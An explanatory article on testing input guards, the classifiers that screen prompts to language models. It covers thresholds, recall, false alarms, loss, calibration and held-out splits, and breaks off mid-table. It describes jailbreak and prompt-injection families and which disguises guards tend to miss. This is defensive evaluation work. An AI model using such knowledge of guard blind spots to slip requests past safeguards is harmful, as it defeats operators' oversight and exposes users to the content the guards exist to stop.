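# Testing an input guard on held-out red-team prompts, category by category

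## What an input guard does and how its errors are counted

An input guard is a classifier that labels a prompt safe or unsafe before a large language model answers it. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents put one in front of the main model because some users find wordings, called jailbreaks, that get past the model's safety training and draw out answers it would otherwise refuse. Most guards are separate components, so an operator can change the guard without retraining the main model. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) make this point in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* about their own small guard for Russian and English. Many guards can also check the main model's replies, and some systems run both an input guard and an output guard.

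A guard can fail either by passing an attack or by flagging a prompt from someone who meant no harm. Testing a guard means counting both kinds of failure on prompts whose correct labels the tester already knows.

### The path of one prompt

When a user types a question into a chatbot, the application sends the text to the guard before the main model writes anything. The guard computes a score, usually between 0 and 1, where a higher number means the prompt looks more like an attack. The application compares the score with a threshold and passes the prompt unchanged to the main model if the score is lower. A score above the threshold means the guard has flagged the prompt.

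The application determines how to respond to the guard's verdict. Oblakov and colleagues treat an unsafe verdict as a triage signal, after which the application may block the prompt, refuse it politely or rewrite it. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a gentler approach, where the application puts the guard's short explanation before the prompt and sends both to the main model.

The application can also escalate the prompt to a slower and better classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) does this with two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one are flagged, and a language model classifies the rest. When a guard that needs little compute escalated 8% of prompts this way, the pair made fewer weighted errors than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

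Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses a similar cascade. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one version in which about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. A first stage that refused a tenth of all users would be useless, but here a first-stage flag only triggers a second check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a later version of the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic. So anyone who reports a cascade's error rates has to say which stage's flags they counted.

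The threshold itself can come from a default. Oblakov and colleagues simply take whichever of "safe" and "unsafe" gets the higher score, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. The more careful method starts from harmless traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write it as

τ = the (1 − α) quantile of { s(x) : x in C }

where s(x) is the guard's score for prompt x, C is a set of benign prompts and α is the share of false alarms that the operator will accept. With 1,000 benign prompts and a budget of 1%, the operator puts the threshold where about ten of them score above it. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs, in one of their tests, so that the system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. No attack prompt enters this calculation. The operator chooses how many false alarms to tolerate, on traffic that resembles C, and then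 has to measure how many attacks the guard still catches.

### Kinds of guard

The text-only guards that need the least compute are small classifiers. A typical one is Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, an existing text encoder that Meta fine-tuned to classify prompts as benign or malicious. It has 86 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot. Meta also offers a 22-million-parameter version, which takes 19 milliseconds per prompt on a data-centre GPU, compared with 92 for the larger one. Both process at most 512 tokens (word pieces) at a time, so an application has to split a longer document into segments and scan each one. Neither identifies the category of harm. As Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* describes, they return the probability that a prompt is malicious, and an operator can set a threshold anywhere on that scale.

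Generative guards are language models that developers have fine-tuned to write a verdict. Some of them name a category and some don't:

- Llama Guard, also from Meta, writes "safe", or "unsafe" and the codes of the hazards involved, out of fourteen that the industry consortium MLCommons has defined. The wrapper that Mozilla.ai documents in *Llama Guard* gives no score.
- Qwen3Guard writes "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and a category. The middle label is for prompts on which reasonable policies differ. In strict mode the operator counts them as unsafe and in loose mode as safe, as the Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, explain.
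- WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, answers yes or no to three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The Mozilla.ai page *WildGuard* lists neither a harm category nor a score among its outputs.
- HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the guard of Oblakov and colleagues, emits a single token, safe or unsafe.

A guard that doesn't output categories can still get a score for each one if the test prompts are labeled by category. Oblakov and colleagues attached harm categories to part of their data and used them to break down the results of a model that answers only safe or unsafe.

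A probe is a small classifier that developers train on the main model's activations, the long lists of internal numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. It reads these instead of the text. Since the main model has to compute the activations anyway, a probe adds almost nothing to the running cost. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of theirs at less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model classifier's. Their probe covers one kind of misuse, cyberattacks, and gives no finer category. A probe returns a score, so the operator can adjust the threshold. The main drawback is that a company renting its main model through someone else's interface usually cannot see the activations.

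The last kind needs no training. An operator writes an instruction that describes what to flag, gives it to a general-purpose language model together with the user's prompt, and reads the answer. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compared four designs and chose a guard of this kind, partly because a hybrid of retrieval and a language model, though more accurate, needed more infrastructure. This kind of guard names a category only if the instruction asks for one. It also typically returns a decision without a score, which makes it hard to tune. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tried four wordings of the instruction on the same prompts. One wording caught 11% of the attacks hidden in documents and flagged 1.4% of the benign prompts; another caught 93% and flagged 18.9%. An operator who wants something in between has to write and test another wording.

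### Hits, misses and false alarms

A test might have 100 attack prompts and 900 benign ones. "Positive" means the guard flagged the prompt, and "true" means the guard was right.

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Benign prompts | 18 (false positives) | 882 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

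Recall is the share of attack prompts that the guard flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Many papers call it the true positive rate or the detection rate. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the guard flags, 18 of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, 90 of 108, or 83%.

Recall and the false positive rate each use a single row of the table, so adding prompts to the other row doesn't change them. Precision uses both rows, so it falls as attacks become rarer, and in real traffic they are usually far rarer than one in ten.

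Accuracy, the share of all prompts that the guard labels correctly, is 97.2% in this example, but a guard that never flagged anything would still score 90%.

Recall alone doesn't mean much either. Fomin tested a public injection detector from the company Deepset, which caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts. It would have looked nearly perfect on a test set that contained only attacks. Such sets are common. Oblakov and colleagues compared guards on nineteen benchmark groups, and they report only recall for the seven that have no benign prompts.

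F1 squeezes precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 comes to 0.87. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so high recall alone does not give a good F1. F1 also depends on how strict the guard is. In strict mode, the largest Qwen3Guard scores 91.4 (out of 100) on Aegis, a set of safety-labelled prompts, and 68.9 on ToxicChat, which consists of real user prompts. In loose mode, the same model scores 76.0 and 82.8, so the better mode depends on the benchmark. The Qwen Team's headline average uses the better mode for each benchmark, a choice that an operator with one live system does not have.

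The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, can be computed without choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. A guard that returns only a decision produces a single point on the plot instead of a curve.

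AUC summarizes how well a guard ranks prompts fairly well, but it's a poor guide to what the guard will catch in use because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would block half the users. Meta reports that the first version of Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 on its private English benchmark but caught only 21.2% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. The second version had an AUC of 0.998 and caught 97.5% at the same false positive rate.

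Tehabsim and colleagues found a more extreme case in a detector that uses a model's activations. For one group of attacks, which append a machine-optimised string to the request, the AUC was 0.942. The detector caught 11.4% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The AUC was high because every attack scored above about 92% of the benign prompts, but most scored just below the threshold, which only about 5% of benign prompts exceeded.

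Some papers report the whole set of measures. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) tests a classifier built on the text encoder BERT and gives an AUC of 0.994, accuracy of 0.982, precision of 0.97, F1 of 0.943 and recall of 0.917, all on the same test. Only the recall shows directly that the guard missed about one attack in twelve.

### Harm category and evasion family

A test should record each attack prompt's harm category and evasion family separately. The harm category is what the prompt asks for, such as help with weapons or fraud. The evasion family is how the attacker disguises the request, such as by role-play, altered spelling or translation into a less common language. A request about card fraud can be plain or use any of these disguises, and so can a request about weapons. A guard might catch every plain request about fraud but miss most of the role-played ones.

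Published taxonomies often mix kinds of harm with ways of disguising a request. Qwen3Guard has nine categories for prompts. Eight are kinds of content, such as violence or copyright violation, and the ninth is "jailbreak", so a weapons request inside a role-play fits two categories. Oblakov and colleagues classify disguises separately from harms. They distinguish attempts to override the system's instructions, attempts to reframe a harmful request, and changes to the surface of the text that preserve its meaning.

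Guards differ in which of the two properties they are meant to detect. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 labels a prompt malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. Llama Guard detects harmful content. In Fomin's comparison, Llama Guard flagged 97.4% of plainly harmful requests and 28.9% of jailbreaks, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 36.7% and 48.5%. By Meta's definition, Prompt Guard 2 makes no error when it lets through a plainly harmful request that doesn't try to override instructions. A tester therefore has to decide what counts as an attack before counting misses, and should base that decision on what the operator needs to stop, because the guard's own definition may leave out much of it.

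Attacks also differ in how they reach the model. In a direct attack the user types the hostile text. In an indirect one, somebody else has planted instructions in a web page, an email or the output of a tool, and the model comes across them while working for a user who has done nothing wrong. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a first Prompt Guard with a separate label for each. Meta dropped the injection label in version 2 because the objective had proved too broad to be useful. (Usage is loose here: some authors say "prompt injection" only for the planted kind, others for any attempt to override instructions.)

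An input guard can catch an instruction planted in a document only if the application passes the document through it. Many applications check only what the user types. Even when the text reaches the guard, the guard may not support its format. For example, Fomin left Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard out of his tests on agents' tool calls because neither can represent a tool's description.

### Where the test prompts come from

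Testers get many of their attack prompts from red-teaming, in which people or programs try to break a system under controlled conditions so that its owner learns where it fails. Both the attacks and the benign prompts should be held-out, meaning that the developers kept them out of the guard's training, because a guard can do well on examples it has seen without having learned anything that carries over to new ones. Developers can hold out anything from a few prompts per source to whole sources, and testers need to report which was done.

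Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports results for both kinds of failure. Adding an input and an output classifier to a Claude model reduced the share of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of harmless queries rose by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. These numbers describe the whole system, including the model's own refusals, so they are not the input guard's recall and false positive rate.

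Both rates are also averages. At 4.4%, about 440 of the 10,000 prompts succeeded, but the rate doesn't show whether those were spread across every kind of attack or all used one disguise that works nearly every time. The extra refusals could likewise fall on users at random or mostly on chemistry students. Whoever runs the guard needs to know which attacks get through and which harmless users it blocks.

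## Why a low training loss does not show that the guard works

While training a guard, developers usually watch the training loss, which is the average penalty for the guard's scores on the training examples. A program called the optimiser adjusts the guard's internal weights to reduce this loss. A falling loss means that the guard fits the training examples better on average, but a guard with a very low loss can still miss most attacks of one kind.

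### Cross-entropy and its categories

The usual penalty is cross-entropy. For a guard with two labels, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, write it as

L = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

where n is the number of examples, pᵢ is the guard's score for example i, and yᵢ is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign prompt. The score here stands for the probability that the prompt is an attack. For any one example, only one of the two terms counts. An attack costs −ln p, so it costs 0.105 if the guard scores it at 0.9, 0.693 at 0.5 and 4.605 at 0.01. A benign prompt costs −ln(1 − p).

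If every example belongs to one category, the same sum splits into

L = Σₖ wₖ Lₖ

where Lₖ is the mean loss within category k and wₖ is that category's share of the data. Benign prompts form one or more categories of their own. The weights depend only on how many examples the developers collected, whatever harm a miss in that category would do.

At a threshold of 0.5, the guard misses an attack only if it scores 0.5 or lower, so every miss costs at least ln 2, or 0.693. An attack that the guard catches can cost almost nothing. If r is the guard's recall in a category, then

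wₖ Lₖ ≥ wₖ (1 − r) ln 2

If a category makes up 1% of the data and the guard's recall on it is 20%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.693 = 0.0055. The guard could therefore miss four out of five attacks in this category and have a mean loss only 0.0055 higher than if it had caught them all with near certainty.

The same inequality implies that a guard with a mean loss of 0.06 mislabels at most 8.7% of the training examples (0.06 divided by 0.693). The guard could still mislabel every prompt in a category that makes up 1% of the data, because 1% is within that limit. To be sure of 80% recall in that category from the mean loss alone, a developer would need a loss below 0.0014.

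### A choice between two checkpoints

During training, developers save copies of a guard, called checkpoints, and later pick one to release. In a hypothetical case, a rare category of attack makes up 1% of the data.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the other 99% | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| Loss on the rare category | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Mean loss | 0.0634 | 0.0566 |
| Recall in the rare category | 85% | 30% |

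The mean loss is 0.99 × 0.060 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0634 for A and 0.99 × 0.045 + 0.01 × 1.20 = 0.0566 for B. A developer who chooses the lower loss releases B, which misses 700 of every 1,000 attacks in the rare category, while A misses 150. B has the lower mean because its loss is slightly lower on the other 99% of the data. A would have the lower mean only if the rare category made up more than about 1.8% of the data.

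Computing the loss for each category would reveal the problem, but this requires knowing each example's category, and developers often know it for only a small part of the data. Oblakov and colleagues had harm categories for about 38,000 of their 464,000 training rows. Machine-learning researchers call this problem hidden stratification, where a class with a single label contains unmarked subgroups on which the model does badly.

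Some training methods minimise something other than the mean loss. Group DRO, which Fomin discusses, minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. It would favour checkpoint A here, but it too needs someone to define the groups in advance.

### Confidence that changes no verdict

The loss can also change when the guard's verdicts do not, and labelling the categories would not fix this. If an attack's score rises from 0.90 to 0.999, its loss falls from 0.105 to 0.001, but the guard flags it either way. If another attack's score rises from 0.01 to 0.40, its loss falls by 3.7, but the guard still misses it. A rise from 0.45 to 0.55 lowers the loss by only 0.2, even though the guard now catches an attack it had missed. Once a guard labels every training example correctly, the optimiser can keep reducing the loss by pushing the scores closer to 0 and 1.

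Temperature scaling can lower a classifier's loss without changing any of its verdicts. A classifier normally computes its score p from a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). Dividing every logit by the same number T, the temperature, moves all the scores towards 0.5 when T is above 1, but none of them crosses it. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, applied this to six general-purpose language models instructed to flag unsafe content, choosing the T that gave the lowest loss on half of the test items and evaluating the result on the other half. The best values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, a sign that all six models had been far too confident. Scaling made their scores much more accurate as probabilities but did not change any verdicts.

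The order of the scores also stays the same. If an operator adjusts the threshold to match the new scores, the guard catches the same attacks and blocks the same users as before, even though its loss is different.

### Thresholds other than 0.5

The minimum loss of 0.693 per missed attack applies only at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold t, the minimum is −ln t, which is 0.051 when t is 0.95. At that threshold, a guard could miss every attack in a category that makes up 1% of the data and add as little as 0.0005 to the mean loss. Operators who set the threshold from a false-alarm budget, as Cunningham and colleagues did, have to accept whatever threshold the benign prompts produce, and the training loss does not take that threshold into account.

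A guard can also score worse at a threshold of 0.5 than it would at another. Lek and colleagues tested Google's ShieldGemma 2B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of prompts with replies, and got an F1 of 26.2 out of 100 at 0.5. The area under its precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, was 90.9. The guard ranked unsafe items above safe ones quite well, so another threshold, probably a lower one, would have given a much better F1.

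### Loss on tokens other than the verdict

For a generative guard, the training software usually averages the loss over tokens, and the developers decide which tokens to include. Oblakov and colleagues include only the verdict and the end-of-output marker. Since the marker always follows the verdict, a guard soon learns to predict the marker almost perfectly. If the software gives both tokens equal weight, the loss it reports is about half the loss on the verdicts.

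The verdict has much less effect on the training loss when the guard also writes an explanation. In a 50-token output, a verdict loss of 1.20, like checkpoint B's on the rare category, adds only 0.024 to the average loss per token. That average can fall because the guard gets better at phrasing explanations, even while its verdicts get worse.

Loss on other tokens can still be worth having. Lek and colleagues built a guard, LLaDA-Guard, that hides some of the prompt's words and estimates how probable they are under the label "safe" and under the label "unsafe". It flags the prompt if "unsafe" makes the words more probable. The training loss has two parts:

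L = L_mod + λ L_gen

L_mod is the cross-entropy on the resulting verdict, L_gen is the penalty for predicting the hidden words badly under the correct label, and λ sets the balance between them. Scoring the text this way gave an average F1 over five datasets about four points higher than asking the same trained model for a verdict directly. But the total loss partly measures how well the model predicts ordinary wording, so a developer cannot translate it into recall.

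In some guards, a lower loss on certain tokens means worse behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe that scores a conversation after each token, but the training data had only one label per conversation. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless words and only one later turns harmful. Cross-entropy on the shared opening is lowest when the probe scores it 0.5, but the right score is close to 0.

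They changed the loss in two ways. They averaged the logits over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger a flag, and they weighted each token's loss by

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

where zₜ is the averaged logit at token t. Tokens with low scores then have almost no weight, and the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm costs a lot.

Losses with different weights are not comparable, so the team could not choose the best variant by finding the smallest loss. They compared the share of attacks that got through each variant instead. They set each variant's threshold to give the same refusal rate on WildChat, then ran it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. The variant with both changes let the fewest attacks through, and the one with neither let the most through.

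### Training data unlike the attacks to come

Learning any feature that separates attacks from benign prompts in the training data will lower the loss, even if the feature separates them only in that data by coincidence. Lek and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by giving guards a prompt piece by piece and recording the score after each piece. In one example, the words "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving them elsewhere in the prompt could reverse it. WildGuard's F1 score was nearly the highest of the thirteen guards they compared, but it flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

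Even a small mismatch between training and test data can matter. Oblakov and colleagues trained their guard on requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, but they converted a few letters differently in the training examples than in the test examples. An early build missed 67.5% of the harmful test requests with this disguise. After the team aligned the two versions and rebalanced the disguised training examples, the guard missed 12.5%. Because they made more than one change, the alignment may not explain the whole improvement. The training loss could not have revealed the mismatch, because the training data did not contain the test version of the disguise.

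Fomin measured a similar effect across whole datasets. One of his probes had an AUC of 0.997 on new prompts from datasets it had trained on, and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Reweighting the training examples did not close the gap.

### Loss on held-out data

Developers can compute the same loss on held-out prompts, mainly to detect memorisation. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, the guard has started to memorise its training examples. Held-out prompts from new sources can also show that a guard transfers badly, but prompts from the same datasets as the training data may share its accidental features and so hide the problem. In both cases, the held-out loss is still an average over categories, changes with the guard's confidence, and does not account for the deployed threshold.

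Hu's six models show how far held-out loss and recall can diverge. He tested them on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, and roughly half of the items were harmful.

| Model | Loss | Harmful items missed | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.730 | 54.1% | 9.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.263 | 10.2% | 40.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.422 | 7.7% | 84.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.506 | 7.5% | 27.2% |
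| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.534 | 8.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.441 | 26.1% | 15.1% |

OLMo had the lowest loss of the six models but missed more than half of the harmful items. Qwen2.5-32B labelled the most items correctly but had the second-highest loss. OLMo was wrong more often than most of the others, but it was less confident when it was wrong. A program that gave every item a score of 0.5 would have had a loss of 0.693, which is lower than that of all six models.

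None of these models was trained specifically as a guard, and training with cross-entropy might have reduced their overconfidence. But Lek and colleagues found similar reversals among models that were trained as guards. They report the average loss over seven held-out datasets and the average F1 over six of them, leaving out the one that has only harmless prompts. Their own guard had the lowest loss, 0.326, and the highest F1, 84.9, so the two measures can agree. But ShieldGemma 27B had a loss of 0.508 and an F1 of 35.7, while Llama Guard 4 had a loss of 1.687 and an F1 of 75.8. Someone choosing between those two by held-out loss would have picked the guard with less than half the other's F1.

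### What the loss is good for

The training loss is the quickest way to notice that training has gone wrong. If it does not fall, or suddenly rises sharply, the data or the training settings are probably at fault, and the developer can stop the run before doing a full test.

A natural baseline for judging whether a loss is low is a guard that gives every prompt the same score. When half the prompts are attacks, the best such guard has a loss of 0.693. When 1% are attacks, the best such guard scores every prompt at 0.01, so it catches no attacks at a threshold of 0.5, yet its loss is 0.056, slightly lower than that of either checkpoint in the example above.

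On held-out data, the loss also says something about calibration, which means how well a guard's scores match real frequencies. If a guard is calibrated, about 80% of the prompts that it scores at 0.8 are attacks. This matters to applications that use the score itself, for example to decide which prompts a person should review. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists negative log-likelihood, another name for cross-entropy, among the common measures of calibration. Because the loss also depends on how well the guard separates attacks from benign prompts, researchers often report expected calibration error as well:

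ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

The expected calibration error (ECE) compares the guard's confidence, the probability it gives to its own verdict, with its accuracy. The N verdicts are sorted into bins Bₘ by confidence, and each bin's gap is the difference between its average confidence and the share of its verdicts that were correct. A bin with 95% confidence and 80% accuracy has a gap of 15 points. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin.

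In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration error of nine guards on twelve benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, at 14.4%. Most of its verdicts came with more than 90% confidence. On a set of jailbreak prompts, its F1 was 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%. An operator could have used its verdicts on those prompts, but its confidence scores would have been badly misleading.

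*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a classifier that always outputs the overall share of positives is perfectly calibrated, although it cannot tell one prompt from another. In Hu's test, OLMo had a calibration error of 0.127, among the lowest of the six, but its error was 0.063 on benign items and 0.310 on harmful ones. Calibration error therefore needs a breakdown by category as much as the loss does.

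Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a guard's least confident verdicts are the ones most likely to be wrong. Hu calculated each model's error rate on the items that would be left if people reviewed the half on which it was least confident. Gemma's error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the remaining half. OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, even though its calibration error was lower than Gemma's.

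Operators can often improve a guard's calibration without retraining it. Temperature scaling needs labelled prompts. Liu and colleagues had good results on prompt classification with contextual calibration, which corrects a guard's general lean towards one label and needs no labelled prompts. Neither method measures how many harmless users the guard will block. *ConformalGuard* (2026) notes that temperature scaling does not guarantee the false positive rate at any particular threshold, so the operator still has to count false alarms on benign prompts at the threshold in use.

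## Keeping test prompts separate from training data

Held-out prompts can still have a lot in common with the training data. How much depends on what else the developers kept out of it.

Testers can separate test prompts from training data in at least seven ways, listed here roughly from the loosest to the strictest.

| What stays out of training | What the test can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
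| Prompts picked at random | Memorisation of exact wordings | Reliance on reworded copies |
| Seed prompts with all their variants | Failure on new requests | Reliance on one dataset's style |
| A whole dataset | Reliance on one source's style and format | Failure on kinds of attack that other datasets also cover |
| A whole attack category | Failure on an unfamiliar kind of attack | Weakness against new authors of familiar attacks |
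| All the work of some red-teamers | Reliance on individual attackers' habits | Methods that nobody in the group tried |
| Attacks from after a cut-off date | Decay as attackers change their methods | Changes after the test ends |
| A reserved set, used once | Optimism from choices made on development data | Anything the set does not contain |

The order is not exact. Next month's attacks may be near copies of this month's, which would make them an easier test than an unfamiliar dataset. A reserved set differs from the others in how developers use it, so it can contain any of the other kinds of prompt.

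### Random splits and reworded copies

A developer with a single set of labelled prompts usually shuffles it, trains the guard on perhaps 80% and tests it on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this until every prompt has been used for testing. With five folds, the developer splits the set into five parts and trains five guards, each on four parts, then tests each guard on the part left out of its training. Either method exposes a guard that has only memorised its training prompts word for word.

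Attack collections contain far fewer independent prompts than their size suggests. Suppose each seed prompt has ten variants and each variant has a 20% chance of landing in the test set. A test prompt then has, on average, 7.2 other variants of the same seed in the training data, and the chance that it has none is 0.2⁹, about one in two million. The guard therefore only has to recognise another version of a request it has already trained on.

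The remedy is to give each seed an identifier, copy it to every variant, and put the whole group on one side of the split. A benign look-alike written from a seed belongs in the same group. For prompts that arrive without identifiers, a program can look for near-duplicates by comparing the short sequences of words or characters in each pair of prompts. A common measure is the Jaccard similarity:

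J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of sequences in the two prompts. *Gate AI*, a report by Ryle Goehausen and Marcus Sousa on a commercial injection detector, uses both methods. It groups prompts that share a parent or have a similarity of about 0.8 or more, then runs cross-validation twice on 12,111 samples, once row by row and once group by group. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the detector gains from copies. The headline scores come from the row-by-row run, so a reader should look for the other one as well.

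Splitting prompts by seed still leaves the same disguises in both the training and test data. Many attacks consist of a request and a wrapper, the text that disguises it, and red-teamers reuse the same wrapper for hundreds of requests. Oblakov and colleagues found that the wrappers for one family of attacks in the attack half of S-Eval, a public benchmark, appeared word for word in their training data. Their guard caught 99.6% of that family and 78.4% of the remaining 9,000 attacks. The family may also be easier to catch, but a tester who wants to know how well a guard catches attacks with unfamiliar disguises has to group prompts by wrapper as well as by seed.

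### Leaving out a whole dataset

Prompts from one dataset share seeds and wrappers, and often the same few people wrote them and the same script formatted them. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing removes all of this overlap between training and test data at once. For each dataset Dᵢ, the developer trains a guard on all the other datasets and tests it on Dᵢ.

Fomin ran this on 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails and tool outputs, attempts to extract a password, ordinary company email and general questions. Two datasets used the same password game, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 rounds of testing. The main guard was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta.

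This probe had an AUC of 0.996 under five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. The chance that a random benign prompt scores higher than a random attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

Three other language models showed the same pattern. Between cross-validation and LODO, the AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, from 0.998 to 0.845 for Qwen-3.5-4B and from 0.998 to 0.829 for Qwen-3.5-2B. Cross-validation would have been little help in choosing among the four models because it scored them practically the same, while under LODO the best and worst differed by nine points.

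For the six datasets with an official test set, Fomin also compared the Llama probe's accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

| Dataset | New prompts from the same dataset | Whole dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (attacks and benign prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (attacks and benign prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
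| Enron (company email, all benign) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset (attacks and benign prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (attacks and benign prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small gaps between them mean little. Deepset's official test set has 116 prompts, so a 2.5-point gap is about three prompts. The large gaps are well beyond this sampling noise.

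Enron's gap consists entirely of false alarms. The probe flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails after training on others from the same collection, and 17.4% when it had trained on none. Without Enron, most of the emails in the training data carried attacks, so the probe may have learned to associate the email format itself with attacks. An operator whose users send a lot of email could avoid some of these false alarms by adding benign email to the training data, so LODO can overstate how many would occur in deployment.

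Part of the drop in performance also comes from the threshold, since the best one for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. But the threshold does not explain the largest gap, on Jayavibhav, where using 0.5 instead of the best threshold lowered F1 by less than one point, which means that the ranking itself had got worse. The pooled AUC of 0.912 is also harder to interpret because it mixes scores from 17 separately trained probes, some of which may score everything higher than others do.

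### Why unfamiliar datasets are harder

In Fomin's collection, eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts. A probe that can identify which of these a prompt came from can therefore label it correctly from the source alone, whatever the request. To test how easy it is to identify the source, Fomin trained a separate classifier to predict the dataset. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, and 89.1% of the time using the raw activations. Guessing would have been right 5.6% of the time.

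So the information is there for a guard to use. Whether it does is harder to establish. Fomin compared each feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after removing one dataset:

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

where wⱼ is the weight of feature j with all datasets in training, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i. A value near 1 means that the feature stays useful whichever dataset goes missing. A value near 0, or below it, means that its usefulness depends on one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a value below 0.5. The count depends on that cut-off: a limit of 0.3 gives 14% of the features and a limit of 0.7 gives 56%.

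However, deleting those 14 features hardly changed the result, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap. The gap also remains among datasets that contain both attacks and benign prompts, where a prompt's source does not determine its label. On five of these datasets, it averaged 12.5 points of accuracy.

Seven remedies from research on domain shift made little difference. Six of them used Llama and the last used Gemma.

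| Remedy | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets, in points |
|---|---|
| Training the guard so that a second program cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder correction | −0.5 |
| Giving each attack category equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and benign prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
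| Deleting 22 features that depended on one dataset | +0.7 |

Accuracy changed much more on individual datasets than on average. Deleting the 16 directions raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21.4 points and lowered it on a set of attacks in tool outputs by 34.4 points. Deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so some of the information that identifies a dataset probably also identifies an attack. Fomin did not search every setting of these methods and leaves open whether a better one exists.

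Fomin also lists limits of LODO. It measures how a guard performs on a different fixed collection of prompts, not against an attacker who adapts to the guard. The result also depends on the choice of datasets. If several were built with similar methods, leaving one out still leaves similar prompts in the training data. An audit found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact copies in another dataset. All the copies were benign, so LODO slightly overestimates the guard's performance on benign prompts.

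Training time also limits LODO, since it needs a new guard for each dataset. A linear probe takes minutes to train. Oblakov and colleagues needed about 5.5 hours on one GPU to train their small guard, so 17 rounds would take about four days. That is still feasible, but training a guard with billions of parameters 17 times may not be. LODO also doesn't test the guard that goes into service, because the developers will train the final version on all their data. It evaluates the method for training a guard, so somebody still has to test the final version.

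### Leaving out a kind of attack

If a developer leaves out one dataset of plain harmful requests but trains on another, the guard still gets practice with that kind of prompt. Fomin measured how much this practice helps by leaving out whole categories.

| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
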